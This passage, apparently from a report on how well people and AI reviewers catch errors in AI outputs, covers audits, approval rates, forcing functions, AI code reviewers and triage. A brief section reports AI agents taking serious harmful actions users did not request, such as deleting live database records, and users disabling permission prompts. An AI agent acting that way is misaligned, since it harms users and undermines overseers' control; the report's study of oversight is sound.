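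| Session | Errors | Scientist | Lead agent | Another specialist | The agent that made the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 3 (12%) | 12 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 64 | 8 (12%) | 31 | 11 | 14 |
| 3 | 57 | 15 (26%) | 23 | 2 | 17 |

The figures of 88%, 88% and 74% are not the scientist's miss rates, because only the first to catch an error gets credit for it, and an agent may have corrected a mistake before the scientist could see it. Of the errors that agents did not catch in their own work, the scientist caught 3 of 16 (19%), 8 of 50 (16%) and 15 of 40 (38%).

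The table could also overstate the scientist's performance, because it counts only errors that somebody caught. If everyone had missed another 20 errors in the third session, the scientist's share would fall from 26% to 19%. The formula for two independent reviews cannot be used to estimate how many errors everyone missed, because once one team member announces an error, the others can no longer find it independently.

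The errors also varied in importance. Across the three sessions, between 32% and 41% of all corrections, including corrections of mistakes by the scientist and the lead agent, required only a clarification. The scientist caught a higher share of errors in the third session, but this could be due to chance. The results also come from one person at one instrument.

Agents tended to find problems in code and logs, while the scientist often found results that made no physical sense. In the third session, for example, the scientist had asked for measurements as little as 0.01 mm apart, and the lead agent had confirmed the setting. The scientist then noticed on a map of the results that the measurements still fell on a grid with 0.05 mm spacing, and a specialist agent found and corrected the fault in the code. The scientist also spotted an analysis that had assigned orientations where the data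 had no valid peaks.

Tracing an error to its source can also go wrong. Luthra and colleagues asked a human annotator to check 21 error histories, and the annotator agreed with 18. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, found more serious problems in a public collection of failed runs by teams of AI agents, where people had labelled the agent responsible for each failure. In some runs, a content filter had shut down the lead agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The labels blamed an agent other than the lead in 21 of 25 such runs. An organisation that relied on such labels could spend time repairing the wrong part of the system.

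### What an approval rate leaves open

Most organisations have no audit of this kind, but many can easily count approvals. The 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission requests is consistent with almost any miss rate. If 20 of 1,000 requests are dangerous and a user rejects 30, those 30 could include all the dangerous requests or none of them.

A rising approval rate is just as ambiguous, because the agent may have become more reliable or its users may have stopped reading. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the second possibility "approval fatigue". Telling the two apart requires some information about which requests were dangerous. Anthropic got this information for paid testers by planting commands, but not for people working on their own projects.

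From May to June 2026, Anthropic also had an AI model grade the worst harm in each of a set of real-use sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, on the level of deleting records from a live database. The figure was 2.4% for sessions in which an automatic check approved the agent's actions.

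These figures suggest that harmful actions do get past users in everyday work, but they don't give a miss rate, because they cover only flagged sessions from accounts that had agreed to share data and leave out the harmful actions that users refused. Users also choose how to run the agent, so the two groups of sessions may have involved different work. Some of the harmful actions may never have appeared in an approval prompt, because users can create rules that let certain commands run without one.

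High approval can also reflect better work. Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* describes a comparison of summaries from 1,294 hospital stays, half written by AI and half the clinicians' originals. Twelve doctors judged them without knowing which were which, and approved 92% of the AI-written summaries with only minor changes, compared with 70% of the clinicians'.

The AI may have made fewer errors than busy clinicians. But its errors may also have been harder to notice, like the plausible abbreviations in the emergency department. Checking the approved summaries against the patients' records could distinguish between these explanations by showing how many errors remained in each group.

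Software companies have a similar problem with code. Anthropic reports that teams using its automatic check deliver about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program), but this figure does not measure defects. In the effort model, if reviewers who miss 10% of errors have to cover 25% more code in the same total time, their miss rate rises to 16% and they miss roughly twice as many errors.

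Bug reports cannot fully replace an audit. A defect in a popular feature may produce a complaint within hours, while one in a rarely used feature can stay hidden for years. Recent code will look cleaner than older code because people have had less time to find its defects. A fair comparison between AI-written and other code would have to account for the code's age, use and difficulty, and for how long reviewers spent on each change.

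### How much people check

Some errors are missed because no one reviews the agent's actions before they run. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point either turned off permission prompts or set the program to stop prompting them about shell commands, which can change or delete files. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off. Approval rates exclude actions that run without a prompt, so an organisation could have attentive reviewers and still let most of an agent's mistakes through.

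Surveys give a broader but less detailed picture of checking. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build AI agents, analysed responses about 86 systems in regular or pilot use, and interviewed 20 teams. Of the systems, 74% were assessed mainly by human evaluation, and 68% carried out at most ten steps before a person intervened. The interviewed teams often kept a domain expert as the final judge of the agent's output.

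This shows how much organisations depend on reviewers, but not how much of the output those reviewers read. A team could rely on human evaluation by having experts test each new version of an agent, without anyone reading its daily output. Ten steps may also be a little work or a lot, depending on whether each one looks up a number or writes a program. Several of the interviewed teams said their agents did in minutes what took people about ten times as long. A reviewer cannot keep up with such an agent if checking its work takes nearly as long as doing it by hand.

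The respondents were also not a random sample. Pan and colleagues recruited them between July and October 2025 through AI events, an online course and professional networks, and caution against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The respondents were describing systems they had built, and may have viewed the checking more favourably than the people who did it. Even an accurate survey of reviewing hours would not measure what share of errors reviewers missed.

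### Errors that reach publication

Published mistakes show that review can fail. In cases like the invented court decisions described earlier, investigators can trace one error through each stage of checking, which they cannot do with a survey.

A published error does not always mean that a reviewer missed it. In February 2024, Frontiers in Cell and Developmental Biology published a peer-reviewed paper with AI-generated figures, including a rat with impossible anatomy and meaningless labels. It retracted the paper within days. The publisher said that one reviewer had raised concerns about the figures but the authors had not responded to them. The journal had published the paper without acting on the reviewer's warning.

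Cases like these cannot show how often errors get through, because nobody counts the reviews that went well or the errors that never came to light. They also tend to involve mistakes that outsiders can easily confirm. Anyone with access to a legal database can check whether a court decision exists, but finding a wrongly expanded abbreviation in a child's discharge summary requires the medical record and some knowledge of medicine. A collection of news reports may therefore contain many invented citations and few wrong abbreviations, regardless of which error reviewers miss more often.

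## Tests of ways to reduce missed errors

Trials of remedies should count false alarms and reviewing time as well as misses, because reviewers miss fewer errors if they simply become more suspicious. The experiments on typed corrections and accountability concerned reviewers' effort. Other trials have addressed the rarity of errors, the influence of the AI's answer on reviewers, reviewers' lack of knowledge, and the amount they have to read.

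### Feedback that makes errors look common

Labelling companies often mix items with known answers into the work and tell people whether they got them right. Epping and colleagues used this practice to counter the prevalence effect in a field experiment on DiagnosUs, an app where people compete for small cash prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 participants judged whether white blood cells were cancerous. A third of the images had known answers, and participants received feedback on these and won prizes based on them. The remaining images represented the real work, and 20% of those cells were cancerous in every group.

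The researchers set the share of cancerous cells among the feedback images at either 20% or 50%. They also had some people answer yes or no and others give a probability on a slider.

When half the feedback images showed cancer, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the real work but raised more false alarms, as expected if they had shifted their criterion for calling a cell cancerous. The change takes no extra reviewing time and suits work where a miss does much more harm than a false alarm. Epping and colleagues recommend measuring performance on a separate set of items whose correct answers are known, with the same prevalence as the real work.

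Asking for probabilities helps when several people judge the same image. Someone who thinks a cell is 45% likely to be cancerous and someone who thinks it is 2% likely would both answer "no". A vote would treat them alike, while an average of their probabilities would reflect how likely each of them thought cancer was.

People's probabilities can still be too low or too high across the board. Epping and colleagues corrected them with the formula

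ln[*f*/(1 − *f*)] = *α* ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] + *β*,

where *p* is the stated probability and *f* the corrected one. The images with known answers supply the values of *α* and *β*. A positive *β* raises every probability, and an *α* above 1 moves probabilities further from 50%. With *α* = 1 and *β* = 1, for example, 35% becomes 59%, which changes the verdict to "cancerous", while 5% becomes only 13%.

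The researchers corrected each person's answers, averaged nine people's corrected answers for each image, and then corrected the average. The table gives approximate results for the groups whose feedback matched the real work.

| Source of the label | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One person, uncorrected | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| One person, corrected | 58% | 3% |
| Nine people, yes/no answers | 28% | Under 3% |
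| Nine people, corrected individually only | 55% | Under 3% |
| Nine people, corrected individually and as a group | 9% | 3% |

Correcting individuals' probabilities alone made misses much more common. Epping and colleagues suggest that the correction may overshoot when each person has judged few images with known answers. Another possible explanation comes from signal detection theory, where the uncorrected error rates imply a *d′* of about 1.5. If misses and false alarms count equally and 20% of cells are cancerous, the best criterion for a person with that *d′* gives a miss rate of 57% and a false alarm rate of 5%, close to the corrected figures. The correction may therefore have worked as intended, since its purpose was to make each person's probabilities accurate, not to prevent misses.

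The average of nine people's estimates needs its own correction because it doesn't count their agreement as extra evidence. If only 20% of cells are cancerous and nine people each give the same cell a 40% chance of being cancerous, all nine have seen something suspicious. The true probability is then well above 40%, unless they are all reacting to the same misleading feature, but the average is still 40%.

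In a batch of 1,000 images with 200 cancerous cells, full correction would leave about 18 misses instead of 56, with about 24 false alarms. Full correction also helped AI models trained on the labels. Models trained on the yes/no labels missed 24% of cancerous cells, and those trained on the fully corrected labels missed the fewest of any group with matched feedback.

The method needs nine judgements per item and enough known errors to estimate the formula. This is practical for images that take seconds to judge, but rarely for long reports. If 1% of outputs were wrong, 200 items with known answers and the same error rate would contain about two errors, far too few for a reliable correction.

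### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes people think before they accept an answer. One version asks for the reviewer's own judgement before showing the AI's. In an influential experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, such features reduced overreliance on AI more than explanations of its answers did, but people tended to find the most effective versions frustrating (described in Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, 2026).

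Later results are mixed. In an experiment where 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, three forcing methods did not reduce bias, according to *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting people from manipulative chatbots.

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026) reports a trial that also found no benefit. In the trial, 48 people classified recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper describes them as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Half saw the AI's answer before they listened. The other half listened and answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. The AI's accuracy fell over four blocks of ten recordings, from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

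Every AI answer in the last block was wrong, so agreeing with the AI meant missing an error. Participants who had judged first missed 48% of these errors, and those who saw the AI's answer first missed 35%. The gap could be due to chance, since a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 2 points in favour of judging first to 27 points against it. Over the whole experiment, the two groups performed about equally well.

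People who judged first formed their own judgements but, like some of the pathology experts, gave up correct ones after seeing the AI's. Their unaided answers stayed about equally accurate throughout, and in the last three blocks they were more accurate than the answers people gave with the AI's help.

Their confidence in their unaided answers also fell faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants doubted themselves because the instructions gave the AI's accuracy as 96%. When asked afterwards about the experiment, only three people in each group mentioned that the AI had become less reliable.

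The last block was an unusual test because few real systems fail on every case. The researchers had also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, which may have confused people. Still, even when the AI was wrong only half the time, people were less accurate with it than without it.

An organisation could use independent verification, which compares the reviewer's first answer with the AI's and doesn't let the reviewer change it. This creates more work. Suppose the AI is right on 95% of yes/no questions, the reviewer is right on 70%, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 32% of questions, and somebody else must settle each one, although the AI is wrong in only about one in nine of these disagreements. On 30% of the questions the AI gets wrong, the reviewer will make the same mistake and the error will go unnoticed. Blind coders in earlier studies also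 shared some mistakes.

Ghosh and colleagues tested forcing questions on longer outputs. They had 214 online participants review AI-written drafts and the plans behind them for five tasks, three of which contained errors. Before judging a draft, one group answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, another considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

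People who answered questions about assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts. Those who answered questions about changed steps accepted the most, even though participants rated these questions as more helpful. Neither group differed significantly from people who answered no questions. An analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks linked the questions about assumptions to less accurate feedback than no questions, so the experiment gives little reason to adopt them.

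A warning about a particular answer may work better than a general prompt to think. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 72 doctors to work through six medical cases with or without warnings about ChatGPT's advice. The researchers planted a serious error in the advice for three cases. Doctors in the warning group saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy on a benchmark, and a score and traffic-light signal for each piece of advice, based on ratings by three other AI models.

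These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The score measures their reasoning across all six cases, so it does not show how many errors they missed. The traffic light also works only if the other models detect ChatGPT's mistake. If all three make the same mistake, the doctor sees a green light beside a wrong answer.

### Help for reviewers who cannot judge the answer

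Judging first helps little when reviewers have no idea what the right answer is. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways for people to check AI systems that know more than they do. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested two simple methods on questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the AI was right about three-quarters of the time.

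In their first study, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5. The half who first read an argument by the AI for each answer moved less towards the AI's preferred answer. On average, someone who began undecided would have ended up 74% sure of that answer if they had read the arguments, compared with 83% if they had not.

An exploratory analysis found that the arguments made people more accurate when the AI was wrong. But resisting the AI lowers accuracy when it is right, and the planned tests found no overall benefit. People who read the arguments got 73% of the questions right, compared with 69% for those who didn't and 75% for the AI alone. Promising people a £6 bonus for questioning the AI effectively also made no clear difference.

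Some people did expose the AI's mistakes. The researchers examined 72 conversations in which the AI's initial answer was wrong but the person answered correctly. In 40 of them, the person got the AI to contradict itself or worked out the answer from its replies to different questions. In another 20, the AI gave the right answer later in the conversation.

The second study gave people much more time. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, who each read GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Half also received six suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up. People with the suggestions answered 73% of the questions correctly, and people without them answered 74% correctly. Accepting every GPT-4 answer would have scored 75%.

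Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Several people said this was because they had found nothing to contradict it. A reviewer who does not know which fact would expose an error can read for 20 minutes, find several true statements that fit the answer, and trust it more as a result.

The suggestions were also poor. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that on average only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Better suggestions might have helped, but an AI that misinterprets a question may also fail to identify its own mistake. Shi and colleagues found a similar problem with AI assistance, which lowered people's accuracy where the model was wrong.

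### AI systems as reviewers

An AI reviewer can point to a specific fault, which is easier to check than a whole output. In an early test, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024) trained a model to criticize code written by ChatGPT. The critic caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported some that didn't exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

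By 2026, false alarms had become the main weakness of many AI reviewers. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models on code that describes digital circuits. The test contained 114 designs, each with a correct and a faulty version, and simulations confirmed which was which. Most of the faults were real mistakes by AI models. Each reviewer saw the specification and one version at a time.

Eleven of the 12 models missed at most 3.5% of the faulty versions, but the share of correct versions they rejected ranged from 2% to 59%. Half the versions in the test were faulty. The last two columns of the table apply the same error rates to 1,000 pieces of code, 50 of them faulty.

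| AI reviewer | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Faults missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 2 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 13.2% | 0 | 125 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% | 2 | 275 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% | 1 | 559 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% | 13 | 391 |

If an engineer needs ten minutes to dismiss a false alarm, dismissing all of GPT-5.4's would take about 46 hours and Claude Haiku 5.5's about three. Engineers who find that most warnings are false may also start to dismiss real ones.

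These calculations assume that the miss rate stays the same when faults are rare. This assumption is more plausible for an AI reviewer than for a human one, because a model that judges each piece of code in a fresh session has no memory of a long run of correct code.

Mahmud reduced false alarms by changing the prompt. By default, the models gave a verdict and then a reason. Telling them to trace the logic step by step and give their reasons first raised the accuracy of three models by 11 to 16 percentage points, mostly because they rejected correct code less often. Asking the same model five times and taking the majority verdict did not help, because the five answers were identical for more than 90% of items.

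An AI reviewer can also give the wrong reason for a correct flag. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the faulty versions but identified the fault in only 41%. A person who checks the stated reason and finds it false may conclude that the code is fine. Across all 12 models, though, the stated reason was right for 94% of correct flags.

The choice of test errors also affected the results. On 42 designs with both real and artificially inserted faults, the models missed 5.6% of the real faults and 1.8% of the inserted ones. A company that tests its AI reviewer only with inserted errors could therefore underestimate how often it misses real ones, and the same could happen with human reviewers.

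A second AI review may find more errors if a different model does it. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help*, planted 150 errors in 30 outputs from Claude Opus 4.6, which included code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by a model from another company found 56.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from combining different models.

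These reviewers also produced many doubtful flags. Song reports that a single review by Claude in a fresh session scored 28.6% on a measure combining the share of errors found with the share of flags that match a planted error. Given how many errors two such reviews found, more than half of one review's flags probably matched no planted error, though some may have identified real faults that had not been planted. In Song's earlier work, a second round of review by the same model increased false alarms by 62% and found no more errors.

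### Sending people the most doubtful outputs

When reviewers cannot read every output, an organisation can send them the ones most likely to be wrong, which is called triage. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) tested triage on two collections of English sentences with translations into formal logic. GPT-4 wrote the translations in MALLS, and MALLS's creators said that people had checked the test set. Brunello and colleagues found that 42 of the first 100 translations in that test set were wrong, as were 42.5% of the 275 they examined in FOLIO.

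An AI model then judged each translation and proposed a replacement for any that seemed wrong. People reviewed the translations that the model flagged as doubtful. Accuracy reached 90% after they had reviewed about 20% of the FOLIO items and 5% of the MALLS items. Without this guidance, they would have had to review more than 76% of the items to reach the same accuracy.

To raise accuracy in FOLIO from 57.5% to 90%, a reviewer has to correct about 76% of the errors. A reviewer who picks items at random and never makes a mistake would have to read about 76% of the collection to do this.

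Triage can account for only part of the saving in work. People who review 20% of the items can correct at most 20%, which would raise accuracy on FOLIO to 77.5%. The AI's corrections must have added at least another 12.5 percentage points on FOLIO and 27 on MALLS. An organisation that used the model only to choose which items people review would therefore save much less work. Even with the AI's corrections, one item in ten was still wrong.

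The value of triage also depends on how reliably an AI reports lower confidence when it is wrong. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient had developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each system stated its confidence in its answers, and those below a chosen threshold would go to a clinician. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 answered similar shares of the questions correctly (72.8% and 72.5%), but to meet a reliability target of 76%, clinicians would have to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's.

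No clinician reviewed those answers. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that reviewers would get 90% of the cases sent to them right. If reviewers got only 75% right, the reliability of the Sonnet 5 arrangement would fall by 4.4 points, nearly all of the 5-point safety margin that the researchers used when setting the threshold. Reviewers could well do worse than assumed, because triage sends them the hardest cases. Overall reliability can exceed the reviewers' success rate only if the AI's confident answers are more accurate than the reviewers' answers.

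Nobody would review the errors that the AI makes confidently. By a rough calculation from the published figures, more than half of Sonnet 5's wrong answers would have gone unreviewed.

Suppose, for example, that 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and an AI marks 200 outputs as doubtful, including 35 of the wrong ones. A reviewer who finds errors at the rate used earlier (*k* = 0.5) can spread their review time over all the outputs or spend it only on the doubtful ones.

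| Total reviewing time | Errors that escape if all outputs are checked | Errors that escape if only doubtful outputs are checked |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 minutes | 30 | 18 |
| 2,000 minutes | 18 | 15 |
| 4,000 minutes | 7 | 15 |

Triage is better when time is short, but it can never reduce missed errors below 15. It may help slightly more than the table suggests, because errors make up 17.5% of the doubtful outputs, compared with 5% of all outputs, which should weaken the prevalence effect.

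With 1,000 minutes, the reviewer misses only 8% of the errors among the doubtful outputs, but 36% of all errors escape. The second figure would not show up in the reviewer's own record, so someone has to check a random sample of the confident outputs to detect the problem. A sample of 100 would contain about two of the 15 hidden errors on average, but it would contain none about 15% of the time.

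### Rechecking disagreements

A model can also help after the review by selecting verdicts to recheck. Yu and Menzies (2017), in *FAST²*, developed this idea for researchers who screen thousands of papers to find the few relevant ones, which made up between 0.8% and 2.6% of the papers in their four test collections. A simple model learns from the screener's decisions as they are made, and the screener periodically rechecks the few that differ most from the model's predictions. Yu and Menzies report that this corrected most of the mistaken decisions with little extra work.

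The method needs an adjustment for AI outputs. A reviewer who misses an error has agreed with the AI that made it, so comparing the verdict with that AI's answer won't expose the missed error. The comparison has to be with another source, such as a different model or a model trained on the reviewer's other decisions. McAleese and colleagues' critic did something similar when it found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless.

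Rechecking adds little review work if the second model raises few false alarms. Suppose reviewers have accepted 932 outputs, of which 20 are wrong, as in the batch of 1,000 described at the start. A model that catches half of those errors and wrongly flags 2% of the correct outputs would send back 28 outputs, 10 of them wrong. If it wrongly flagged 29% of the correct outputs, as GPT-5.4 did with circuit code, it would send back about 274 to find the same 10 errors.

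### Advice without a direct test

Common suggestions include limiting reviewers' workloads, rotating reviewers between tasks and giving reviewers overlapping parts of the work. None of the experiments on AI outputs described so far randomly varied any of these, so the evidence for each is indirect.

The results from radiologists who read at double speed and from the long sessions of Anthropic's testers partly support a workload limit, but neither shows how many outputs a reviewer can safely check in a day. Reviewers also might not use the extra time to check more carefully, since most of the people who searched for coins saw no need for a second pass.

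Moving reviewers to a different AI system might interrupt a gradual loss of care like that seen in the second checkers of chemical products. But it could also make reviewers miss more errors overall, because they would no longer be checking a system whose typical mistakes they had learned to recognise.

Giving reviewers overlapping parts of a report should expose more errors that span parts, as in the earlier model of four reviewers. But reviewers in that model work just as hard when someone else is reading the same pages, whereas real people who monitored an automated system in pairs checked it less when they expected to be judged only as a team. A trial could test whether overlap helps by planting contradictions between distant sections of AI-written reports, randomly assigning teams to separate or overlapping parts, and giving every team the same total hours.
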